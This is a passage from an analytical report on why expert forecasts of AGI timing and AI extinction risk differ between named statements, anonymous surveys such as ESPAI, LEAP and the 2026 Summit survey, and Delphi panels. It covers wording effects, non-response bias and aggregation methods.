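The leaders' dates can also change within months. In autumn 2024 Hassabis said that AGI could come "as soon as 10 years" from then. The following January he estimated three to five years. That seems at least five years shorter, although the first figure was the soonest he thought possible and the second was what he thought probable. He spoke under his own name both times, so being named cannot by itself account for the change. The experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 also raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. Some of the difference between a leader's statement and a panel's answer a year later may therefore come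 from real changes of mind.

#### Inside information

Company heads see unreleased models and internal test results. If this access explains why they forecast early dates, panellists who work in industry should also expect faster progress than academics do. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences among the four types of expert, and few of these were statistically significant.

However, this is not a strong test. The industry group included staff from many well-funded AI companies, and even at the most advanced of them, a researcher may see much less than the chief executive. Industry experts were also the hardest to recruit. Of the 1,640 people on the organisers' industry list, 57 (3.5%) completed at least one survey, compared with 96 of the 881 (11%) on the policy list. The people closest to the newest systems may have been too busy or unwilling to answer.

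Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers so that the sample resembled the people they had set out to study, and their main conclusions did not change. But reweighting can correct only for characteristics that the organisers can observe. If two engineers have similar jobs and publication records, but only the one who expects AGI in 2040 joins the panel, reweighting cannot recover the other's forecast of 2028.

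#### Financial interest

Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'*, writes that many researchers regard the leaders' claims as "marketing spin". Outsiders can't tell from an interview whether this is true of a particular leader. One who says AGI will arrive in 2028 might privately expect it in 2035 and want to impress investors. Another may have built a company around AGI and persuaded himself that it will arrive in 2028, in which case he would give the same date on a confidential form.

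LEAP links part of its experts' pay to their accuracy scores, which past surveys rarely did. This incentive is much weaker for forecasts about AGI than for questions the organisers can settle soon.

#### Who becomes a company leader

People who think AGI is near have a good reason to start or run a company that tries to build it, so the leaders could be candid and still give much earlier dates than the panel's median.

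### Rob Bensinger's survey on existential risk

Naming respondents could also change their estimates of how dangerous AI is. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Bensinger removed the respondents' names before publishing their answers.

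One reader had collected about 15 estimates of this kind. Most came from people at the same organisations, speaking for themselves, so he expected the survey's estimate to fall near the middle of the list, but it was about the fourth highest. This started a debate about whether the people who worry most about AI keep their estimates private.

Bensinger suspected that optimists were more willing than pessimists to publish an estimate. He argued that someone who calls a danger unlikely but worth attention sounds like a careful scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crackpot. Pessimists might also fear that a high number would cause panic or encourage companies to race one another. He added that with so few public estimates, chance could have a large influence, especially if the first person to publish was an optimist and encouraged other optimists to do the same.

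His explanation mostly describes a selection effect. Another reader described a reporting effect in his own behaviour. When talking to people he expected to be put off by high probabilities of transformative AI, he had twice unintentionally given figures that later struck him as uncharacteristically low. He had even felt uneasy about entering his true estimates in an earlier survey that he believed was anonymised, because he was giving 65% where he expected respected colleagues to say 10%. This is only one person's recollection, but unlike the statistics in this debate, it compares the same person's answers to different audiences.

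The reader with the collection doubted that anonymity explained Bensinger's high estimates, because three earlier surveys had also hidden respondents' names and all had produced notably lower ones. Two of the three were poor comparisons, since one dated from 2008 and the other questioned AI researchers in general. The third was a closer match because its 75 respondents came from some of the same organisations as Bensinger's. They gave a median probability of 10% and an average of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. The question covered more kinds of disaster than Bensinger's, including deliberate misuse, which should if anything have raised the figures.

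Much of the difference seems to come from who answered. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, but 1 of the 43 who gave that information in the other survey. On Bensinger's second question, the MIRI staff averaged 80% and the 22 people from other named organisations averaged about 28%, so the average for all 27 was about 37%. If MIRI's share had been the same as in the other survey, the average would have been about 29%, much closer to 23%.

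Bensinger also pointed out that the other survey gave respondents a list of probabilities, with 14 choices below 10% and only two above 90%, whereas his own let them write any number. The list might have made low answers seem more normal. His respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high, and he acknowledged that they might have leaned towards his view. Removing names from the published results does not prevent this, because respondents may also adjust their answers to suit the organiser.

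One survey result suggests that people were privately less pessimistic than Bensinger had thought. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like his first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. He attributed part of the gap to changes in the field since 2017, but also took it as a reason to doubt his original prediction.

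### The 2026 Summit on Existential Security

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on extreme risks, asked attendees similar questions. They published, without names, the answers of the 59 respondents who agreed to public sharing. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 and a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. AGI meant a system that could fully automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, whether or not anyone used it to do so.

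Asking for consent could have distorted these results if people with certain views were more likely to refuse. Suppose 20 more people answered but would not let the organisers use their replies. If all 20 expected AGI later than everyone else, including them would raise the median to 2035 at most, because 73% of the 59 gave a date no later than that. If all 20 expected it earlier than everyone else, the median would be no earlier than 2031.

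The risk estimates are less secure because they vary more. The middle half of the respondents gave figures between 14% and 50%. The median could rise from 25% to as much as 50% if the same 20 people all gave very high estimates, or fall to as little as 14% if they all gave very low ones. A rise is plausible because someone might well refuse to share an estimate of 80% that sounds extreme.

The timing of the consent question would also matter. A respondent who agrees to public sharing before she answers may give a safer forecast, even if it will be published without her name. If she is asked only afterwards, it is too late to change her forecast, though she can still refuse to share it.

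The invitation list probably shaped the results more than consent did. A critic of the survey argued that the organisers had mostly invited people from one cluster of like-minded institutions, and one organiser accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk. Another reader noted that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become leaders in AI safety. The Summit's median of 2033 is 14 years earlier than the 2047 reported for ESPAI's 2023 survey. ESPAI's definition was stricter, and two years of progress separate the surveys, but naming cannot explain any of the gap because neither survey published names.

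### How much of each gap could be a reporting effect

None of these comparisons gives a reliable minimum or maximum for the reporting effect, because other influences could hide it. For example, people who make public statements might expect AI 15 years earlier than survey respondents do, but add 5 years when they speak for fear of seeming alarmist. We would then see a gap of 10 years and might attribute it to exaggeration, even though the speakers had given later dates than they believed.

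The Summit survey helps estimate how much company leaders might be exaggerating in public. Its respondents were anonymous and already thought AGI was fairly near, and partly because of this selection, their median was only four to seven years later than the leaders' range of 2026–2029. One respondent said that leaving out physical jobs would have made his own dates one to three years earlier. If the same were true of the whole group, the difference would shrink to between one and six years. Leaders may be giving dates that much earlier in public than they privately believe, but the difference could also be entirely due to their having better information or more optimistic beliefs than the attendees. The estimate also assumes that leaders privately expect AGI no later than attendees do. A leader who privately expects it in 2045 would be exaggerating by much more.

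| Comparison | Gap | Other likely causes | Possible reporting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements and surveys | Surveys 0–20 years later | Who chooses to speak; which statements compilers record; small groups | Up to the whole gap of about a decade, but selection alone could explain it |
| Ford's named and unnamed dates | Named average about 17 years later | Only two people gave their names, one at each extreme | None needed to explain the gap |
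| Company leaders and LEAP | LEAP at least 21 years later | Stricter definition; inside information; beliefs that lead people to run AI companies | Perhaps one to six years if leaders think like the Summit's attendees; otherwise unknown |
| Bensinger's survey and attributed estimates | Survey higher than most | Many MIRI staff; different questions; optimists more willing to publish | Some softening in public is plausible, but its size is unknown |
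| Summit survey and ESPAI | Summit 14 years earlier | Invitation list; easier definition; later date | None from publishing names, since neither survey did so |

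## How wording and recruitment move anonymous AI surveys

Forecasts from surveys that publish no names can still differ by decades. In the 2023 ESPAI, two forms of the same question, each put to randomly chosen respondents, produced forecasts 17 years apart. Another pair of similar questions gave dates 69 years apart. Both differences are larger than the gap of about a decade that AI Impacts found between public statements and surveys. Comparing named with unnamed forecasts therefore tells us little about the effect of naming respondents unless both groups answered the same question in the same form.

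### How ESPAI is run

ESPAI's organisers invite people because they have published research, whether or not they are well known. For the 2023 round, they looked for the email address of everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They emailed about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part. The 2022 round covered only NeurIPS and ICML and had 738 respondents. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML (58% of the total) held very similar views to the full sample, which suggests that the two rounds can still be compared.

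Each respondent spends about 15 minutes answering part of the questionnaire. The organisers send most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which lets them cover many more topics than one person would have time for. In 2023, for example, they asked about 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. Each respondent forecast four of them, which gave about 250 forecasts per task. By comparison, the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) received 1,714 usable answers.

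Before the survey opened, the organisers asked test respondents to talk through what they thought each question meant. They also registered their analysis plan, which makes it harder to choose a method afterwards for its striking result. They published all the questions and the answers, without names, so that others could check the work. AI Impacts now lists a reanalysis of the 2023 data with open-source code.

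### The latest results

AI Impacts published the 2024 round in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. According to Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. (AI Impacts describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 round was larger.)

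For each round, the table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance. The column for all occupations comes from a separate question about when machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people.

| Round | Respondents | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
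| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 HLMI forecast. With either figure, the forecast hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 12 or 13 years earlier in the next round. The forecast for all occupations moved later and then earlier, so anyone describing the change in expectations between 2016 and 2022 could choose the question that suited their argument.

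### Asking for years or for probabilities

In 2023, the answer format shifted the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 17 years. Respondents asked how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach fixed levels put the 50% point in 2040, 17 years away. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within fixed periods put it in 2057, 34 years away. The first group's answers imply that HLMI is more likely than not within 20 years, while the second group's imply that it is not.

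Respondents received one of the two formats at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so a fluke in one round is an unlikely explanation. Each respondent used the same format throughout the survey and had no chance to notice that the other might have led to a different answer.

Grace and colleagues do not explain why the fixed-years format gives later dates. Asking for the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving may lead respondents to assume that it will arrive. A sceptic can reject that assumption only by writing a very large number, whereas the fixed-years format lets her write 5% for every period. The choice of periods may also matter, because someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may take 40 as the far end of the reasonable range and give a high probability only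 for that period. If she answers 10%, 30% and 60%, a straight line between the last two points puts her 50% date about 33 years away.

The question format could also affect comparisons with named forecasts. When a journalist asks an expert when AGI will arrive, the expert is expected to give a date, much as survey respondents are in the fixed-probabilities format. ESPAI's combined forecast for 2023 was 24 years, seven years longer than the forecast from respondents who gave dates. If interviews affect answers in the same way as that format, an expert's forecast in a newspaper could be seven years shorter than the survey's without her holding a different view or slanting her answer.

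The effect matters less when comparing rounds, because the organisers keep the formats the same. When Grace and colleagues compared only respondents who used fixed probabilities, the fall in the HLMI forecast from 2022 to 2023 was still statistically significant. Even the format that tends to produce later forecasts gave 34 years in 2023, compared with a combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

### All tasks and all occupations

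Respondents in 2023 put full automation of labour, which covers all occupations, 69 years later than HLMI, which covers all tasks. This seems contradictory. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expected people to have machines that were better at everything and leave them unused for generations. But slow adoption should not explain the gap, because both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

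A pure framing effect would require the two questions to be the same in substance, but they differed in at least two ways besides the change from "tasks" to "occupations". One difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone answering about occupations could allow for a world war or a ban on AI research, either of which would make the forecast date later.

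In the first section, one respondent's gamma curve gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years. Suppose she also sees a 20% chance that a disaster stops progress for good before HLMI arrives. Without the assumption, she would multiply each probability by 0.8, and her 50% date would be only about four years later, at 21 years. Her date would move by decades only if she thought such a disaster almost as likely as not, so the missing assumption probably explains only a small part of the difference.

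The order of the questions may have had more influence. Before asking about all occupations, the organisers asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and to estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just written "80 years" for a judge or a nursery teacher can hardly give an earlier date for all occupations together. The HLMI question did not prompt respondents to think of the hardest case.

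Respondents may also have taken the two wordings to mean different things. "Every task" could suggest separate exercises, such as translating a text or assembling a machine, while "occupation" suggests years of responsibility for other people. If so, part of the gap reflects a real difference in what they had in mind. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

As a third approach, they asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at that pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for all occupations. This gives some support to the earlier date, although an estimate for one's own area may not apply to the hardest area.

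### What respondents mean by 5%

Wording can have an even larger effect on estimates of risk. In 2023, ESPAI asked each respondent one of three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In the general version, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. The share was 41% when the question covered only the next 100 years, which leaves less time for a disaster. It was 51% when the question covered only disasters caused by humans' inability to control AI, even though the general version includes those disasters and so should get a probability at least as high. However, only 661 people answered the version about control and 1,321 answered the general one, so the four-point difference could be due to chance.

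The medians were further apart, at 5% for the general version of the question and 10% for the one about control. Most people choose round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more.

This also affects one of the headline results from 2024. Portfolio reports that the median for the general version doubled, from 5% to 10%. But across all three versions, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose by only about four points, from about 47% in 2023 (weighted by the number who answered each version) to 51% in 2024.

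Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, found a far larger effect among the public. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median extinction risk of 5%. Others first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. Karger and colleagues added the examples and changed the answer format at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop.

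If AI researchers react in the same way, ESPAI's 5% could reflect almost any belief about the risk. AI Impacts thinks a large effect is unlikely. A researcher who believed the risk was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole percentage would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they meant what they wrote while everyone who wrote 5% meant a minuscule probability. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines have probably come across other small probabilities, yet their estimates were similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents.

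The first of these arguments depends on the researcher having an estimate in mind before choosing a number. Joshua Blake doubted this in the online discussion that followed *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024). He guessed that many respondents had written 5% to mean "small chance, don't know", and treated the median as an upper limit on what researchers believe. A list of rare events may give such respondents a scale they lack. But a list of very rare events will tend to lower their answers whatever the true risk is, so we have no good reason to trust 1 in 15 million more than 5%.

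AI Impacts knew of only one experiment that had found this effect, and its participants were not AI researchers. ESPAI could test this by showing the examples to a random half of its respondents. Forecasts of dates should be less affected, because most people have a better sense of 20 or 50 years than of a one-in-a-million chance. Answers to the two formats of the HLMI question differed by a factor of two.

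### A share of experts reported as a probability

Organisers can also change the meaning of a result when they report it. A survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP expert panel asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the AI progress made by then. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's November 2025 announcement of the panel, instead stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader pointed out the difference in a comment and wrote a longer critique.

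A forecast of 23% for the share of panellists is compatible with very different beliefs about AI. Here are three experts who would all give this answer:

- Anna is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway. She sees no chance of a majority for "rapid".
- Ben sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panellist will call it rapid, and otherwise expects none to.
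- Carla sees a 40% chance that 57.5% of the panel will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to.

The institute's summary describes Ben's view correctly, but it overstates how likely Anna thinks rapid progress is and understates how likely Carla thinks it is. In general, if the answers are averages over each expert's possible futures, the chance that a majority will choose "rapid" can be anywhere from zero to 46%. It can't be higher because a majority is at least half of the panel, so a chance above 46% would raise the expected share above 23%.

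The question has the practical advantage that the organisers can poll the panel in 2030 and compare the result with each forecast, even though nobody can measure objectively whether progress has been "rapid". However, experts must predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Someone who expects rapid progress but thinks other panellists are slow to admit it should give a low number.

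The dispute weakens one comparison between company leaders and the panel. An expert who thought rapid progress nearly as likely as not could have given the experts' figure of 23%, so the figure does not establish that they thought the leaders' expectations unlikely to come true. The panel's later forecasts of when AGI will arrive came from a different question, so this objection does not apply to them.

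### Who agrees to answer

These wording effects were measured only among people who took part, and most of the researchers ESPAI invites do not. The response rate was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% but predicted only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. ESPAI's rates are therefore normal for a survey of its size, but non-response can still bias the results.

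The organisers try to keep people's opinions about risk from affecting whether they take part. Their 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Invitees could look at the first three pages of questions without answering any, and of these, only the third mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked left without answering. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

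AI Impacts calculated the most that people who left the survey early could have skewed the result. Even if that 5%, and another 5% who reached the extinction question but skipped it, were the least worried of all, including them would still leave the median at 5%.

The invitation named the organisers, and some researchers may have recognised them as people worried about AI. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with the logos of different institutions, including MIRI and the University of Oxford, and some with no logos. All combinations of logos drew replies from 8–9% of recipients before reminders. She was trying to raise the response rate and changed other details at the same time, so this was not a careful experiment, but a strong effect from the logos would probably have been visible.

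This vagueness protects the estimates of risk better than it protects the dates, because the invitation mentions AI progress but not danger. Researchers who expect a great deal of progress may find the subject more interesting and be more likely to open the survey. If so, the forecasts for HLMI will be too early. But only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive, so there cannot have been very many with a special interest in the question.

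### Checking the people who did not reply

In 2023 the organisers looked up public details of many non-respondents and compared them with those who had answered. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and those who did respond expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But only about one in ten of the researchers invited was a woman, so women made up about 7% of respondents instead of 10%. Even if women's average estimate of some risk were ten percentage points lower than men's, correcting their share would move the overall average by only about a third of a percentage point.

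Public details like these can't show whether people who worry about AI were more likely to reply, so AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on the survey because of a strong opinion on the subject. Their median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

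This is good evidence that worried researchers did not produce the 5% figure by responding in unusually large numbers. It does not rule out the opposite problem, that researchers who think the subject is nonsense refuse to take part. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people do refuse because of their opinions. In 2024 it gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only 12 people used it, and two of them objected, among other reasons, that such research would encourage calls to slow AI down or draw attention from "systemic problems" to distant risks. Both objections seem more likely to come from people who doubt that AI threatens extinction, and their absence would make the survey's risk estimates too high.

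The check also brings back the problem of wording. People who have barely thought about a question are less likely to have joined the survey because of their views on it, so their responses are the best evidence against the objection about recruitment. But they are also the most likely to pick a convenient number or follow a hint in the form, so the objection about what 5% means applies most strongly to them.

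### How much could non-response change?

In the discussion of Grace's post, a commenter called lilly made the strongest case against the 2023 survey. She argued that many AI researchers are not very worried about risk and might have ignored the invitation for that reason. Some leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, and a survey with a 15% rate cannot rule out serious bias. She also questioned whether the results justified paying respondents about $138,000, and suggested offering $100 each to 4,000 randomly chosen researchers.

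Strictly speaking, a survey can't show what all the invited experts think without some assumption about those who didn't respond. Suppose that 15% respond, and 40% of those respondents give at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. They make up 6% of everyone invited. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6%, if no non-respondent agreed with them, to 91%, if every non-respondent did.

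Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the useful question was how large the bias could plausibly be. If *s* is the share of respondents who are worried, and worried researchers are *r* times as likely to respond as the others, the true share is

*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*))

The table applies this to his example of 40% and to the 51% who in 2024 gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment.

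| How likely worried researchers are to respond, compared with others | True share if the survey finds 40% | True share if the survey finds 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 50% | 61% |
| Equally likely | 40% | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 31% | 41% |
| Twice as likely | 25% | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 18% | 26% |

Christiano thought it would be surprising if worried researchers were even twice as likely to respond as others when the invitation did not mention risk. Response rates differed by at most a factor of about 1.5 between groups such as academics and industry staff, and he expected opinions to matter no more than that. He was judging an effect that had not been measured, but his estimate suggests that a large minority of researchers are worried even if the survey exaggerates their number. The 2024 median is more sensitive to this bias. If worried researchers were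 only 5% more likely to respond, the true median would be below 10%.

Higher payments might not help. Grace replied that the organisers had offered $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". The commenter doubted that the rate had really fallen but could accept that the extra money had made little difference. The organisers did find that paying people something increased participation. AI Impacts has since suggested paying a few respondents much more than $50 to see whether people who need more persuasion hold different views.

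Grace also asked why the commenter thought most researchers were unconcerned. The commenter cited conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom thought the survey didn't match what friends and colleagues said about AI. But a professor's friends and colleagues are not a random sample of researchers, and they speak under their own names. If researchers play down their worries for fear of looking alarmist, such conversations would suggest less concern than a confidential survey, even if the survey had reached everyone.

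Christiano considered it a bigger problem that most respondents had not thought much about the long-term effects of AI. A perfect response rate would not solve this, because many people would still be forming their opinions as they answered the survey.

### Other samples, other answers

Other surveys of AI researchers give some idea of how much recruitment can matter. A 2019 survey invited 2,652 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, and 524 (20%) took part. Grace and colleagues report that its median probability for an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 2%, compared with 5% in every round of ESPAI they had run. The results are reasonably close because the two surveys drew on much the same kind of researcher, but the 2019 survey had a slightly higher response rate and found less concern.

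O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, in part to find out whether a few prominent voices in the public debate represented the field. Their sample was 53% larger than ESPAI's in 2023, but AI Impacts reports a response rate of only 4% and says the team does not appear to have described any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. A larger sample reduces random error but does not correct this bias.

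AI Impacts criticized a rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues for apparently excluding 20% of completed questionnaires. The same criticism now applies to AI Impacts, which dropped 472 of 2,052 replies (23%) in its 2024 round because it had invited those people by mistake. Exclusions matter only if they depend on what people answered.

According to Portfolio, only 3% of the researchers in the larger survey named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words. In ESPAI's 2024 round, 46% thought that a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. These figures can all be correct, because a researcher may see a 10% chance of catastrophe, call it a substantial concern when it appears on a list, and still write "misinformation" when asked what worries her most.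 The 3% and the 51% measure different opinions, so the gap between them doesn't show that either survey failed.

Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013 shows how the choice of groups can determine the headline date. They sent the same questionnaire to people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. The table gives each group's median year for a 50% chance of HLMI. This survey defined HLMI less strictly than ESPAI does.

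| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek association for AI | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| Most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

The overall median of 2040 matches the AGI group's and is at least eight years earlier than the other three groups' medians. People at the AGI conferences had by far the highest response rate, so they made up 42% of respondents but only 20% of those invited. They had chosen to attend a meeting about building or controlling human-level AI, so they probably found the questionnaire more interesting than a typical member of the Greek association did. The 2040 date therefore depends heavily on one enthusiastic group, but a reader who saw only the overall response rate of 31%, about twice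 ESPAI's in 2023, might trust it more than ESPAI's date.

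## Expert panels that conceal who gave which answer

In most of the surveys described so far, experts answered without seeing anyone else's forecast. Some organisers instead show experts one another's forecasts and let them revise their own, without revealing who gave which answer. The organisers hope to gain the benefits of discussion without the pressure of knowing who is speaking.

### How the Delphi method works

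The Delphi method is the best-known arrangement of this kind. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* traces it to a project that RAND conceived in 1948 to help the US Air Force forecast the effect of technology on warfare. Japan's science policy institute, NISTEP, has run Delphi surveys since 1971. Daye (2018) reports that in these surveys NISTEP asks experts when an innovation will be made and, separately, when Japanese society will put it to use.

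Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical procedure:

1. The organiser, usually called the facilitator, asks the panelists which issues matter and turns their replies into a questionnaire.
2. Each panelist answers it privately.
3. The facilitator sends everyone a summary without names, usually the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers.
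4. The panelists answer again. Those outside the middle half may have to explain why, and the facilitator passes on their reasons, again without names.
5. The facilitator repeats the process until the answers settle down, then takes the mean or median of the last round.

Suppose seven experts expect a milestone in 2029, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2060 and 2090. The facilitator reports a median of 2040 and a middle range of 2032 to 2060, and asks the experts who said 2029 and 2090 for their reasons. The expert who said 2090 explains that robots still lack a sense of touch. The expert who said 2045 had not considered this and moves to 2055. After reading the reasons for 2029, the expert who said 2090 moves to 2070. The median is still 2040, even though two experts have changed their estimates.

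Writers on the Delphi method call the answers anonymous, but the facilitator normally knows who gave each one. In this report's terms, the answers are confidential, with names hidden from the other panelists and the public.

### Why panels hide names from their own members

In an open meeting, a junior researcher may keep quiet about her forecast of 2060 after a famous professor has said 2030. Rowe and Wright explain that private answers are meant to reduce the influence of dominant people and of the majority, so that panelists judge an idea on its merits rather than its proposer's status. Hiding names should also make it easier for experts to revise their forecasts. An expert who has defended 2090 in front of colleagues may be embarrassed to say 2070 an hour later, but if he makes the change on a second questionnaire, only the facilitator will notice.

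Delphi removes deference to particular people more reliably than it removes herding. A panelist who sees that the median is 2040 may still move towards it, even if she doesn't know who gave which answer.

Names can also be useful information. If the panelist who expects slow progress in robotics has built robots for 30 years, the others have good reason to give her view more weight. i2Insights' *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* (2023) mentions that panelists often want to know something about one another. Rowe and Wright accept that members of a real committee might make good use of what they know about their colleagues' strengths and weaknesses, though they call this conjecture.

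### Delphi compared with other groups

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments on Delphi's accuracy. Delphi panels did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. They did better than "statistical groups" in 12 studies and worse in two, again with two ties. Members of a statistical group never interact, and the researcher averages their answers.

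The second score is less impressive when broken down. In their later chapter, Rowe and Wright report that accuracy rose significantly over the rounds in only five of the 12 favourable studies, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. In five others, Delphi was better more often than not, or by a margin that chance could explain. In the remaining two studies, it was better only under certain conditions. One of these two studies found that Delphi rounds improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. This is only one study, but if the same were true of AI, more rounds would help a panel estimate when AGI will arrive without helping it judge whether AGI will arrive this century.

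Neither score measures the effect of hiding names. Members of a statistical group don't know who gave the other answers either, so comparing them with a Delphi panel tests the effect of feedback and revision. The comparison with open discussion doesn't isolate secrecy, because a Delphi panel also differs from a meeting in its written format, repeated rounds and averaged result.

Comparisons between Delphi panels and the "nominal group technique" come closer to isolating the effect of names. In this technique, people write down their estimates, discuss them face to face, and then write final estimates in private, so they know who argues for what but not who gives which final answer. Two studies found these groups more accurate than Delphi panels, three found no notable difference, and one found Delphi better. Letting people see who is speaking seems to do little harm if they can still give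 their final answers privately. This conclusion is tentative because conversation also lets people explain themselves more fully than a questionnaire does, which could hide some harm from deference. The conference experiment described earlier isolates the effect of names better, because it hid reviewers' names from one another but left their discussion in place.

Most of the evidence on Delphi comes from simplified panels of students who answered factual questions such as the diameter of Jupiter. This could make Delphi look worse than it is, since students with no relevant knowledge have little to teach one another. In one study, panels became more accurate over the rounds when the questions fell within their members' field and less accurate when they did not. The simplification could also make Delphi look better than it is, since another study seemed to show that it beat face-to-face groups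 on factual questions but lost to them on forecasts. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that there are few validation studies and that many of them omit relevant details of how researchers ran them.

### Agreement and accuracy

Panelists' answers usually converge from one round to the next. Whether this makes the average more accurate depends on who moves. Suppose a milestone will arrive in 12 years. Two well-informed panelists expect it in 12 and 14 years, and three others expect it in 25, 30 and 40, so the average is 24.2 years. The facilitator reports this average, and some panelists then move their estimates halfway towards it.

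| Who moves halfway to the average | New average (years) |
|---|---|
| Only the three less-informed panelists | 22.0 |
| All five | 24.2 |
| Only the two well-informed panelists | 26.4 |

The answers are closer together in all three cases, but the average improves only in the first. Rowe and Wright found some support for the first case in an experiment published in 1996, where the panelists who were more accurate at the start changed their answers less. Another theory is that confident people change their answers less, whether or not they know more. One earlier study supported this theory, but Rowe and Wright's experiment did not.

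Their experiment also compared different kinds of feedback. Some people answered again without feedback, some saw the group's average, and some saw other people's reasons without an average. Those who saw reasons changed their answers least, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth. The larger changes in the other two groups did not tend to improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend that facilitators collect reasons from every panelist, including those near the middle, since two people may both say 2040 for different reasons.

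Experts disagree deeply about AI. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data. They think it is more important for decision-makers to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values than to have a consensus. A Delphi panel that reports only its final median leaves out this information.

Delphi is also slow. For *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Services by 2030*, 27 experts answered three rounds of questions between September 2024 and March 2025 and still had not agreed on seven items. If a panel on AI takes half a year, new systems will probably appear between rounds and change some experts' minds.

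### Cooke's method: testing the experts

Delphi normally gives every panelist equal weight. Rowe and Wright recommend this because organisers can rarely tell who the best forecasters are, and people's ratings of their own expertise are unreliable. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a way to identify the best forecasters in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*.

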